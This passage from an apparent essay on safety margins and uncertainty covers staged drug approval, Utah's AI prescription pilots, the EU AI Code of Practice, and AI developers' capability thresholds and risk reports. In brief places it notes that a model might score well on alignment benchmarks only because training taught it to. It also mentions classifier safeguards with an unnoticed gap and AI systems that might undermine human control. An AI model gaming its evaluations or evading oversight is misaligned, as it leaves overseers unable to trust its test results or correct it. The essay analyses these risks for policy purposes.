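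The formal argument for splitting is therefore stronger for model uncertainty than for sampling uncertainty. If the regulator suspects that A's test left out patients whose health had changed, A's value could be anywhere from −0.70 to +0.67, and its share falls to about 49%. Even with unlimited further cases like the old ones, A's share would stay at about half. Less demanding principles don't help much here. One of them rules out a policy only if another does at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that this principle rules out no policies in a class of problems like this one.

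### Adaptive partial approval of drugs

Use of a new drug ordinarily jumps when the FDA approves it. Before approval, only the small fraction of patients in trials get the drug, and afterwards there is almost no restriction, as Manski points out in the slides *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*. In an article with the same main title, Manski (2009) proposes a more gradual process. The FDA would license a company to sell a limited quantity for a limited time while longer trials continued, and would raise the limit as the evidence became stronger. Patients would get good drugs sooner, and the longer trials might expose harms like those of the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004 after five years on the market because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

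Manski has also faced this uncertainty as a patient. He stopped taking the cancer drug nivolumab after 6 of 13 planned doses because of side effects, and the choice was harder because so little was known about the drug's effectiveness and toxicity (Manski, 2025).

The blog Healthcare Economist objects that regulators could hardly justify limiting a beneficial drug, or allowing any sale of a potentially harmful one, but regulators don't know which kind they have. A supporter of the expected-cost rule has a better objection. If B is worth +0.50 per case on average, giving it to only 41% of patients loses about 0.29 per case. Someone who trusts the average would accept that loss only for information that might change a later decision, and the amount of information depends on the number of patients, not the share. In a state with a million renewals a year, 41% would mean more than 400,000 renewals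 by a system with a record of 2,000. At an error rate of 0.237%, about 980 of them would harm someone, although the regulator could have learned most of what it needed from a few thousand. Licences for a fixed number of cases avoid this if the number is small enough, but the regret formula doesn't give that number.

Someone must also decide which patients go first. A lottery gives everyone the same chance and creates two comparable groups, so the regulator can see whether B's users fare better than the rest. Still, some of the losers may suffer harm that B would have prevented, while the winners risk being harmed by faults not yet discovered. If access is first come, first served, the first users may be healthier than later ones, which makes the evidence worse. Healthcare Economist also doubts that insurers would cover a drug before its full approval. If they don't, early access could go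 mainly to people who can pay for it.

Repeated checks also make it more likely that a system passes by luck. Suppose a system's true error rate is exactly 0.1%, and the regulator checks at about 3,000, 4,750, 6,300 and 7,750 cases whether the upper confidence bound has fallen to 0.1%. The system would have a 5% chance of passing any one check, but about an 11% chance of passing at least one of the four. Trial statisticians deal with this by planning the checks in advance and making each one stricter.

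### The record of accelerated approval

The FDA has used a partial version of staged approval since 1992, when it created accelerated approval in response to the AIDS epidemic. A company may sell a drug for a serious disease once trials show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as tumour shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict longer or better life. The company must then test for that benefit in a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails. Unlike Manski's proposal, accelerated approval doesn't cap the number of patients who can take the drug while the evidence is still weak.

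Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2023. Of these, 46 approvals, each for one use of one drug, were more than five years old. Confirmatory trials had shown that the drug extended or improved patients' lives in only 20 of the 46 (43%). The FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, 10 had been withdrawn, and 7 were still undecided after a median of 6.3 years. Over the study period, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6, while the time to regular approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6.

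Regular approval therefore didn't always mean that a drug had shown a benefit patients would notice. Of the 48 conversions in the whole period, 19 rested on longer survival and 21 on progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. The drugs in the other 57% of the older approvals weren't necessarily useless, since some trials were unfinished and others measured something else. For a deadly cancer with few treatments, a 43% chance of a real benefit might justify early approval under the expected-cost rule. But for years, many patients took these drugs, with their side effects, before anyone knew whether the drugs helped.

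Withdrawal can be slow even when the evidence is clear. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature birth. In 2019 a confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit, and in 2020 the FDA proposed withdrawing the drug. The manufacturer contested the proposal, and Makena stayed on the market until 2023.

The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows what can happen when a company gives up before the evidence is gathered. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed unlikely to succeed. A later analysis found a small benefit at the high dose in one trial and none in the other. Ten of the FDA's 11 outside advisers voted against treating the favourable trial as primary evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. In June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval anyway, because the drug removed amyloid plaques from the brain, and gave Biogen until 2030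 to report a confirmatory trial. Medicare then restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials, which limited exposure to the drug in a way the FDA had not. Biogen dropped the drug in January 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial, which left unanswered whether the drug worked.

A 2022 law, the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, addressed some of these weaknesses. It allows the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, makes companies report on progress about every six months, and speeds up the withdrawal of approvals. Starting the trial early seems to matter. FDA oncologists reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022 that withdrawals of cancer approvals took a median of 3.8 years if the confirmatory trial was running at the time of approval, and 7.3 years if it wasn't. Most approvals granted since the law passed are too recent to show whether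 it works. The European Union puts more of the burden on the company, because its conditional approvals expire after a year unless regulators renew them.

### What Utah's acne pilot can detect

Utah asks for evidence and also limits the number of patients. In October 2026, the state approved an AI from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). It chooses among preapproved topical treatments for adults and does not handle oral drugs or severe acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

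For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. Two of them review each case independently, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). From then until the 500th patient, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample of cases, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. ASCO AI in Oncology describes the sample as weekly, while ABC News reports it as 10% a month. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

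The next table gives the chance of at least one harmful error among the first 100 or 500 patients, if each gets one prescription. Reviewers would also have to recognise the error.

| True rate of harmful errors | At least one in 100 | At least one in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.237% | 21% | 69% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 3% | 95% | over 99.9% |

If no harmful errors occur, the upper confidence bound on the rate of harmful errors is about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. The first stage can expose a very bad system, and the two stages together will almost certainly expose one that harms 1 patient in 100. Neither stage can show that the rate is as low as 1 in 1,000. The agreement target is also a weak test with so few patients. If the true rate of physician disagreement with the AI's prescriptions were 8%, the AI would still reach 95% agreement over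 the first 100 about 18% of the time.

Evidence accumulates more slowly in the third stage, when only a 10% sample of prescriptions is reviewed. The AI would have to write another 25,000 prescriptions to bring the reviewed cases from 500 to 3,000. An AI with a harmful error rate exactly at the 0.1% threshold would make about 25 harmful errors in those prescriptions. Reports of side effects would reveal some of them, but not the ones that patients never connect with the treatment.

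These stages may well be enough for acne cream. If the harm from a mistaken acne prescription were only 50 times the benefit of a correct one, rather than the 1,000 times assumed for renewals, the break-even rate would be about 2%, and about 150 error-free cases would be enough. Doctronic's stages are harder to justify on this basis. Its AI renews medicines for conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Yet physicians review every case for only 1,250 patients, 2.5 times as many as for acne.

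Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it left out all injectable drugs for safety but expects to extend its list of medicines, perhaps to diabetes injections, once the system has proved safe. A good record with tablets would be weak evidence about injections, so the state would have reason to return to full review for the new drugs, even if the old ones no longer needed it.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. The state refused because physicians were still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It also stressed that it could change or cancel the pilot if the service missed its safety benchmarks. That was a reasonable answer for the first stage, but it will be less convincing once most renewals go out without a physician's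 review. By then, a suspension would also interrupt treatment for more people.

An expiry date makes a permission easier to end, because the regulator can let it lapse without proving harm. Nolla's permission lasts 12 months unless the state extends it, under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The company also may not disclaim liability for harm its AI causes. But Utah can waive only its own rules. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the AI is a medical device that needs FDA review.

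### Harms that limited use cannot contain

The regret formula assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of people who use a system. If even one use of B could cause the full loss of 1.37 per case for everybody, giving it to 1% of patients would carry the same possible regret as giving it to all of them. Refusal, with a possible regret of 0.97, would then be the better choice. This is unlikely for a renewal service, but it might be true of an AI model that could help someone create a contagious pathogen, because one user would be enough to put everyone at risk.

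A software company can also spread a fault quickly if it skips a staged release. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and it then began releasing such updates gradually. Gradual release works when the fault affects only computers that have the update and the company can reverse it. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can't recall the copies that other people have downloaded, so a small trial has to reveal any serious danger before publication.

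Late harms are a problem even when each one affects a single patient. Nolla could complete its first two stages in 12 weeks, so if a treatment caused harm after six months, physicians would no longer be reviewing most prescriptions when the first cases appeared. If the number of users had doubled every month, it would by then be 64 times what it was at the start. The regulator could make each stage as long as the delay it fears, but that would keep a good service from other patients for that time. A one-year pilot would provide almost no evidence about a harm that takes ten years to develop, as some cancers do, however many patients took part.

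## Whether uncertainty about an AI model can be measured well enough to set a margin

The calculations for A and B depend on errors that testers can count. Companies that build general-purpose AI models also have to guard against catastrophes such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. They can't estimate the rate of these catastrophes from past cases, because the aim is to prevent the first one. European rules still expect the companies to leave a safety margin.

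### The EU Code's safety margin

The expectation comes from the European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald chaired the group that drafted the safety chapter, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The chapter covers the largest models, which at the time meant those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

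Under Measure 4.1, a company that signs must define tiers for each risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and at least one tier must lie above the model's current level. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must suit the risk and take account of three kinds of uncertainty:

- The sources of risk may change, for instance if the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
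- The assessment may be wrong, perhaps because testers failed to bring out the model's full abilities. Companies should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.
- Safeguards may work less well than expected, because people get around them or switch them off.

Very little of this is sampling uncertainty. A company could repeat every test a hundred times and still not know whether its testers had used the model as skilfully as an attacker would. The European standard for beams has a table that accounts for the number of tests, and engineers use their judgement to allow for other sources of uncertainty. The Code deals mostly with those other sources and has no table or formula. Under Measure 3.4, a company may even express the risk in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". If a model is rated "moderate" and the limit is "high", the margin is one category, which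 doesn't show how much room for error there is.

Measure 7.2 also requires a company to send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for accepting a model's risks before putting the model on the market. The justification must include the safety margins the company used and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. These reports could be more useful than a formula, because the Office can compare companies and question the one with the thinnest margin. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the start date for the Commission's powers to demand information, inspect models and order recalls.

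Outsiders have much less to compare, because companies have to publish only summaries of these reports, and only "as necessary". METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, repeats the request for "appropriate safety margins" in its template for company safety frameworks but does not specify how large a margin should be.

### Safeguards for dangers that developers can't rule out

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already had a margin of this kind, stated in words. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, allowed it to keep its ordinary safeguards only if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In May 2025 the company applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model could give serious help to someone trying to make a chemical, biological or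 nuclear weapon. It did so because it could no longer clearly rule this out, although it had done so for every earlier model.

In one of Anthropic's trials, people who planned how to acquire a biological weapon with the model's help scored 63%, and people who had only the internet scored 25%, each give or take 13 points. The scores with the model were thus about 2.5 times as high. In the report it published with the model, Anthropic treated an increase of up to 2.8 times as acceptable and one of 5 times or more as a significant additional risk. On the best estimate alone, the model would have passed. But if we combine the two error ranges, the true increase could be from about 1.4 to 4.4 times. With relative errors that large, the measured increase would have to be about 1.6 times or less for the top of the range to stay below 2.8.

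OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI rates a system's capability as "High" if it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but it applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution.

Neither company needed a precise probability to justify its decision. If safeguards would prevent a harm that costs 100 times as much as they do, they are worthwhile whenever the chance that the model has the dangerous capability exceeds 1%, whether that chance is 5% or 50%. Precision matters much more for an expensive precaution, such as withholding the model, because the break-even probability may then fall in the middle of the range experts consider plausible.

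Safeguards provide a margin only if they work. According to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests, went unnoticed for eleven months. The company then retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low". Its earlier rating had therefore relied on protection that was partly missing. The Code names this kind of uncertainty, but it is hard to see how Anthropic could have quantified a gap it didn't know about.

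In November 2026 Anthropic acted on a danger it expected rather than one it had observed. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 10, reported that the company had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is met when a year of progress amounts to two years at the earlier pace and AI's contribution plausibly explains much of the increase, a definition Anthropic had clarified in April after readers found it unclear. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based its report on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day before the filing, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

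Acting on expected progress gives Anthropic a margin in time. A benchmark result describes a model that already exists, and the research behind that model is older still. If Anthropic waited for a doubled pace to show up in the results, it might be months past the threshold before it noticed. Zinner found that the later of two versions of the filing added an admission that Anthropic had in the past identified such an acceleration only afterwards. Similarly, the Code also requires companies to act when a risk is likely to become unacceptable soon.

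But outsiders can't easily check an expectation. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. The practical effect was also less definite than in 2025, when the decision about Claude Opus 4 brought specific safeguards into force. In November 2026, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met its threshold.

### Measuring the distance to a dangerous capability

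A company could instead build the margin into the threshold. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Deepika Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley proposed setting thresholds well below the level of risk society could not tolerate. If a test then underestimated a model, the company would still have some room to respond.

Setting a margin requires some way to measure it. Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed one in *Safety Cases* (2024), when models were much weaker. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the simplest kind, the developer argues that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe. Developers can support this by showing that the model fails at tasks easier than the ones a catastrophe would require, and the margin is the gap in difficulty between the two. For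 example, a model that can't correct simple mistakes in a standard laboratory procedure probably can't guide a novice through a much harder one.

This works only as long as models fail the easier tasks. In November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of these abilities had saturated, meaning that its models scored too high for the tests to reveal much. If a model solves all 50 tasks in a test, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate on such tasks is at least 94%. But the result doesn't show how much harder a task the model could do, so we don't know how close it is to being able to do the dangerous ones.

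Even failure on every task is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If a model fails all 50 tasks, the upper bound on its success rate is 5.8%. If an attacker can make 100 independent attempts and can tell when one has worked, a 5.8% success rate gives a 99.75% chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a success rate of about 0.05% per attempt, and showing this directly would take nearly 6,000 failures in a row. Fewer failures can be enough if the test tasks are much easier than the attack, but only if the developer is right about how quickly success rates fall as tasks get harder.

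When tests stop being informative, companies turn to other evidence, including the opinions of their own staff. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found faults in a staff survey, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. Staff know the models well, but they may not know how large their own errors are. Scientists in much better-established fields have also misjudged the size of their errors.

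### How often stated error bars are too narrow

In 1941 the American physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence on the speed of light and recommended a value of 299,776 kilometres per second, with an uncertainty of 4. The modern value is about 299,792, so his error was roughly four times his stated uncertainty.

*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff, 1986) checked how common such misses were. It compared old measurements with the best values available later, and counted how often the later value fell outside the 98% range implied by the experimenters' stated errors. This happened with 3 of 27 measurements of the speed of light made between 1875 and 1958, and with 2 of 14 measurements of the strength of gravity. Accurate error bars would have led to about 1 miss in these 41 measurements, rather than 5.

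Physicists can calculate the scatter between repeated readings, but they have to judge whether a faulty instrument or a mistaken assumption has shifted all the readings together. They may also look harder for mistakes when a result disagrees with the accepted value, and stop looking once it agrees. AI testers risk the same bias if they keep adjusting a test until a model gets the score they expected.

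Alexander Shlyakhter, a physicist at Harvard, developed a method in the 1990s for widening error bars to match the historical record. He assumed that the true standard error was larger than the stated one by an unknown amount, and used a number u to describe how much larger it tended to be. For misses of at least three stated standard errors, the chance of a miss of x or more is then roughly

e^(−x / (0.7u + 0.6)).

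Shlyakhter found that a u of about 1 suited physical measurements and a u of about 3 suited projections of population and energy use.

| Size of the miss, in stated standard errors | Chance if the error bars are accurate | Chance with u = 1 | Chance with u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.3% | 10% | 33% |
| 4 or more | 0.006% | 5% | 23% |
| 5 or more | 0.00006% | 2% | 16% |

A physicist's stated 95% range would have to be about twice as wide to cover the true value 95% of the time, and an energy forecaster's would have to be about four times as wide.

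We can apply the method roughly to System A, whose upper confidence bound of 0.073% is 0.023 percentage points above its best estimate. For a one-sided bound like this, u = 1 multiplies that distance by about 1.9 and puts the bound at about 0.09%, so A still passes. With u = 3, the distance is multiplied by about 3.7, the bound is about 0.13%, and A fails. The verdict therefore depends on whether testing an AI system is more like measuring the speed of light or forecasting energy demand. Calculating u for AI safety tests would require a long series of them and later, much better measurements to compare them with, which nobody has.

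The method has another weakness here, because it only multiplies the uncertainty the tester has stated. If A had made 2,000 errors in 4 million cases, its upper bound would be about 0.052%, and even the energy forecasters' correction would raise it to only about 0.057%. Yet if all 4 million cases came from the same simulator, the model uncertainty would be as large as before. Widening a sampling error in proportion to its size makes sense only if the other errors tend to grow and shrink with it, and there's little reason to expect that in AI testing.

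### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg took a different approach in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which concerned calculations of very small risks, such as the risk that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. When scientists calculate a probability, the result holds only if their argument is sound. The total probability of a disaster X is therefore

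P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed).

The first term is the calculated risk multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the risk in that case. When the calculated risk is tiny, the second term can easily be larger, as in Hansson's example of the almost unsinkable ship.

Suppose engineers calculate that an aircraft will suffer a catastrophic failure once in a billion hours, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that they have made a serious mistake and the true rate is once in a million. The overall risk is then about 11 failures per billion hours, and almost all of it comes from the possible mistake. Refining the original calculation would barely change the overall risk. It would be more useful to have another team estimate the rate by an independent method, because both teams would then have to be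 wrong for the danger to go unnoticed.

Ord and colleagues describe a case in which the stated uncertainty did not account for the real problem. Before the 1954 Castle Bravo test of a hydrogen bomb, American scientists expected an explosion of about 6 megatons. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. It did, and the explosion reached 15 megatons. Better measurements of the quantities in their model would not have fixed the prediction, because the model left out this lithium's reaction.

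The formula also shows that this kind of doubt matters more for A than for B. Suppose every error rate seemed equally plausible before the tests. If the test cases represent real patients, A's true error rate has about a 0.04% chance of being above the bar, and B's has about a 41% chance. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the tests are unrepresentative, and that if they are, each system has a 50% chance of being above the bar. A's overall chance rises to about 2.5%, nearly 70 times as high, while B's stays at about 41%. A regulator should therefore ask for more test cases if it is worried about B, and find out where the existing cases came from if it is worried about A.

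The 5% and the even chance are guesses, and we can't get better estimates from the formula. Historians can at least count past mistakes about physical constants, but the comparable record for AI is short.

### The accuracy of AI forecasts and risk reports

In 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on four benchmarks for June 2022. On competition mathematics problems, they expected 12.7% and the best system scored 50.3%. On a broad exam covering school and professional subjects, they expected 57% and the best score was 67.5%. Their forecast was too high on a test of whether systems could withstand deliberately altered images, where they expected 70.4% and the result was 66.6%.

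The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022. Its superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and its specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. Together with Steinhardt's results, this suggests that even careful forecasters have put too little probability on rapid progress, although one such event is weak evidence by itself because events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen.

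The pattern continued in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's team had not expected AI to speed up research substantially. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. After examining Anthropic's internal data, most of METR's team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz was not surprised and thinks others shouldn't have been, because people inside the companies had publicly warned of it.

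Forecasts of test scores can be checked against the results. A company's statement that catastrophic risk is low is much harder to check, because we would expect a year without a catastrophe whether the annual risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. A company could therefore underestimate the risk every year without a catastrophe occurring. After three years without one, the 95% upper confidence bound on the annual risk is still 63%.

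Reviewers can check some of the statements behind the overall rating, as METR did for Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold meant as an early warning.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report, which differed in how close they put the company to the threshold. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of its research. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under 2 and added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied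 a factor of 1.97, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

This was mainly a failure to convey uncertainty rather than to measure it. Anthropic's researchers knew their estimate was close to the threshold and that they might be over it, but a reader of the public report couldn't have guessed this. The researchers also thought the central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July 15. But the estimate was 1.97 and the threshold was 2, which left almost no margin.

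METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. After October 2025 the index rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. The stated interval was therefore too narrow to cover the results of other reasonable assumptions, much as the physicists' error bars often left out mistakes in method. METR, to its credit, showed these alternatives. Given everything it saw, the team would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

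The uncertainty grows when people try to work out what the speed-up implies. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the argument runs as follows:

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If computing power grows at its old pace, methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up is itself uncertain.
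2. Better methods depend on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, researchers' output must rise by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. The easiest discoveries come first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more work, perhaps 10 times as much as before.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times. The calculation fits that figure, but it would have fitted 5 or 20 nearly as well, because its first two steps give results from as low as about 2, if overall progress is 1.3 times as fast, to as high as 25, if it is 3 times as fast. The staff figure came from informal polls in which people voted with emoji reactions, and METR regarded it as very loose evidence.

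### Wider margins or more open evidence

This record suggests that margins should be wide. Physicists underestimated their errors despite their field's centuries of experience, forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and Anthropic twice had to either raise its risk ratings or explain that it had noticed an acceleration late. The Code already tells companies to consider how accurate similar assessments have been, and a company whose past estimates were often too low should assume that its next one may be too.

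A company would have trouble turning this into a usable number. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends about 47% above its estimate of 1.9. If Anthropic had to keep the top of such an interval below 2, its measured pace could be no more than about 1.36 times its old pace. If it also doubled the interval's width to match the historical record for physical constants, the limit would fall to about 1. A margin that wide can make a threshold useless, because even a company whose research had not sped up at all would be on the edge of crossing it.

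A defender of wide margins could reply that this shows how poor the evidence is, and that a company which can't tell the two situations apart shouldn't act as though it can. This is a strong argument for precautions that are easy to take, such as extra monitoring. It is much less persuasive as an argument for stopping all research at a company that shows no sign of acceleration.

The other conclusion is that numerical margins give a false impression of precision, and that companies should focus on producing evidence that others can examine. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of loss-of-control risk, the danger that people can no longer control AI systems, is too immature for anyone to verify companies' safety claims. The claims are too general to prove or disprove, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to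 undermine human control. A model might score well on alignment benchmarks, which test whether it behaves as its developers intend, only because training taught it to do well on them. On this view, a company that announced a safety factor of 2 for such a risk would be stating a ratio of two unknown numbers.

Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible, so that readers can form their own views. Researchers at rival companies could then copy methods that work, which they can't easily do through private channels. Scientists outside the industry, who stand to gain less from moving fast, could join the debate about standards. Publishing the evidence would also make it harder for a company to hire a lenient evaluator, because other experts would see how weak the investigation was.

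The assessment of Anthropic shows what readers lose when evidence is withheld. The company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that readers therefore had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Cotra read the public version and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, when the company had said only that it might do so imminently. Readers can't tell who was right because they can't see the evidence on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

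Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit. If fast AI progress is dangerous, publishing how a company sped up its research might increase the danger that the evidence was meant to reveal. But the company also has a commercial interest in secrecy, and outsiders can't tell which reason explains a particular redaction. Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. In its own investigation of a security incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, METR described its methods but left out the prompts and code.

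Access for a few trusted reviewers is a partial substitute, and its value depends on the terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review of a different part of the August report, drew only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They could judge whether the argument followed from the evidence in the report, but they had little means of discovering evidence the report left out.

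Companies have to decide whether to release a model before scientists agree about it, so they need a margin even when the evidence is open. But open evidence lets people disagree about the margin without also having to guess at the facts. If a developer publishes its test tasks, the number of attempts and the tools its testers used, a cautious regulator can double the error bars and a less cautious one can leave them alone. Neither can do the calculation if the developer publishes only the word "low".

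## What waiting for better evidence gains and costs

A company or regulator that distrusts its evidence can also wait for more. Waiting is most valuable when nobody can undo the decision and there is a good chance of learning something that would change it. But if the system would save lives, people die during testing whom it would have saved.

### Keeping a choice open

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained the value of waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considered land that people can develop now or later but can't restore afterwards. Suppose a dam would earn $20 million but destroy a valley worth either nothing or $30 million, with equal chances. The valley is worth $15 million on average, so building the dam looks better by $5 million. Now suppose ecologists will know the valley's true value in a year, and a year's delay costs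 $2 million in lost revenue. If the government waits, it can build the dam and earn $18 million if the valley turns out to be worthless, or keep the valley if it is worth $30 million. Those outcomes average $24 million, which is $4 million more than the dam would earn if built now.

The government in this example is not averse to risk and cares only about average outcomes. Waiting is worthwhile because the government can still act on what it learns, which it could not do once the valley was flooded. Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. He showed in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* that planners who replace uncertain values with averages make irreversible choices too often.

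Approving a prescription service is easier to undo than building a dam. Suppose System B would handle 10,000 renewals a month and, as before, has an 80% chance of a true error rate of 0.003% and a 20% chance of 0.237%. A month of testing on another 10,000 cases would tell the two apart, because B would make about 24 harmful errors if it were bad and probably none if it were good. On the scale used earlier, where a harmful error counts as a loss of 1,000, delaying approval by a month means an expected loss of about 7,800 in good service. Approving B at once means an expected loss of about 2,700 for every month that a bad B would stay in use. A regulator who could detect and withdraw a bad B within two months should therefore approve it now, and one who would need three months or more should test it first. The FDA needed about four years to get Makena off the market after a trial found no benefit,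 so a regulator can't assume that withdrawal will be quick.

Delay can also do irreversible harm, since a patient who dies waiting for a treatment can't benefit from its later approval. Yet expecting better evidence can even justify less caution today. In *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility*, Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich (2000) modelled a society whose consumption adds to a stock of something that may be harmful, such as greenhouse gases. If scientists will soon know how harmful it is, people can cut back later if necessary, which makes consumption today less risky. But consuming less today would leave them better able to respond if it proves very harmful.

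Which effect is stronger depends on people's attitudes to risk. For a common family of utility functions, expecting to learn more is a reason to consume less now only if people would accept a 50-50 bet that would either double or halve their consumption. Many economists think people would refuse that bet. This result assumes that society can adjust freely later. If earlier choices could not be fully undone, society would also have the kind of reason to hold back that Arrow, Fisher and Henry described.

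### A break-even calculation

Suppose a medical AI system will save 50 lives a month if it is sound, but has a 10% chance of containing a hidden fault that would kill 1,000 people before anyone could stop it. If the fault exists and hasn't yet been found, each month of testing has a 50% chance of finding it.

Releasing the system immediately would cause 100 expected deaths from the fault. A month of testing would halve that to 50, but because the system has a 90% chance of being sound, the delay would also mean 45 fewer expected lives saved. The first month is therefore narrowly worthwhile. A second month would avert only another 25 deaths and would again mean 45 fewer lives saved, so the developer should stop after one month, with a 5% chance of an undetected fault.

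In general, another month of testing is worthwhile as long as

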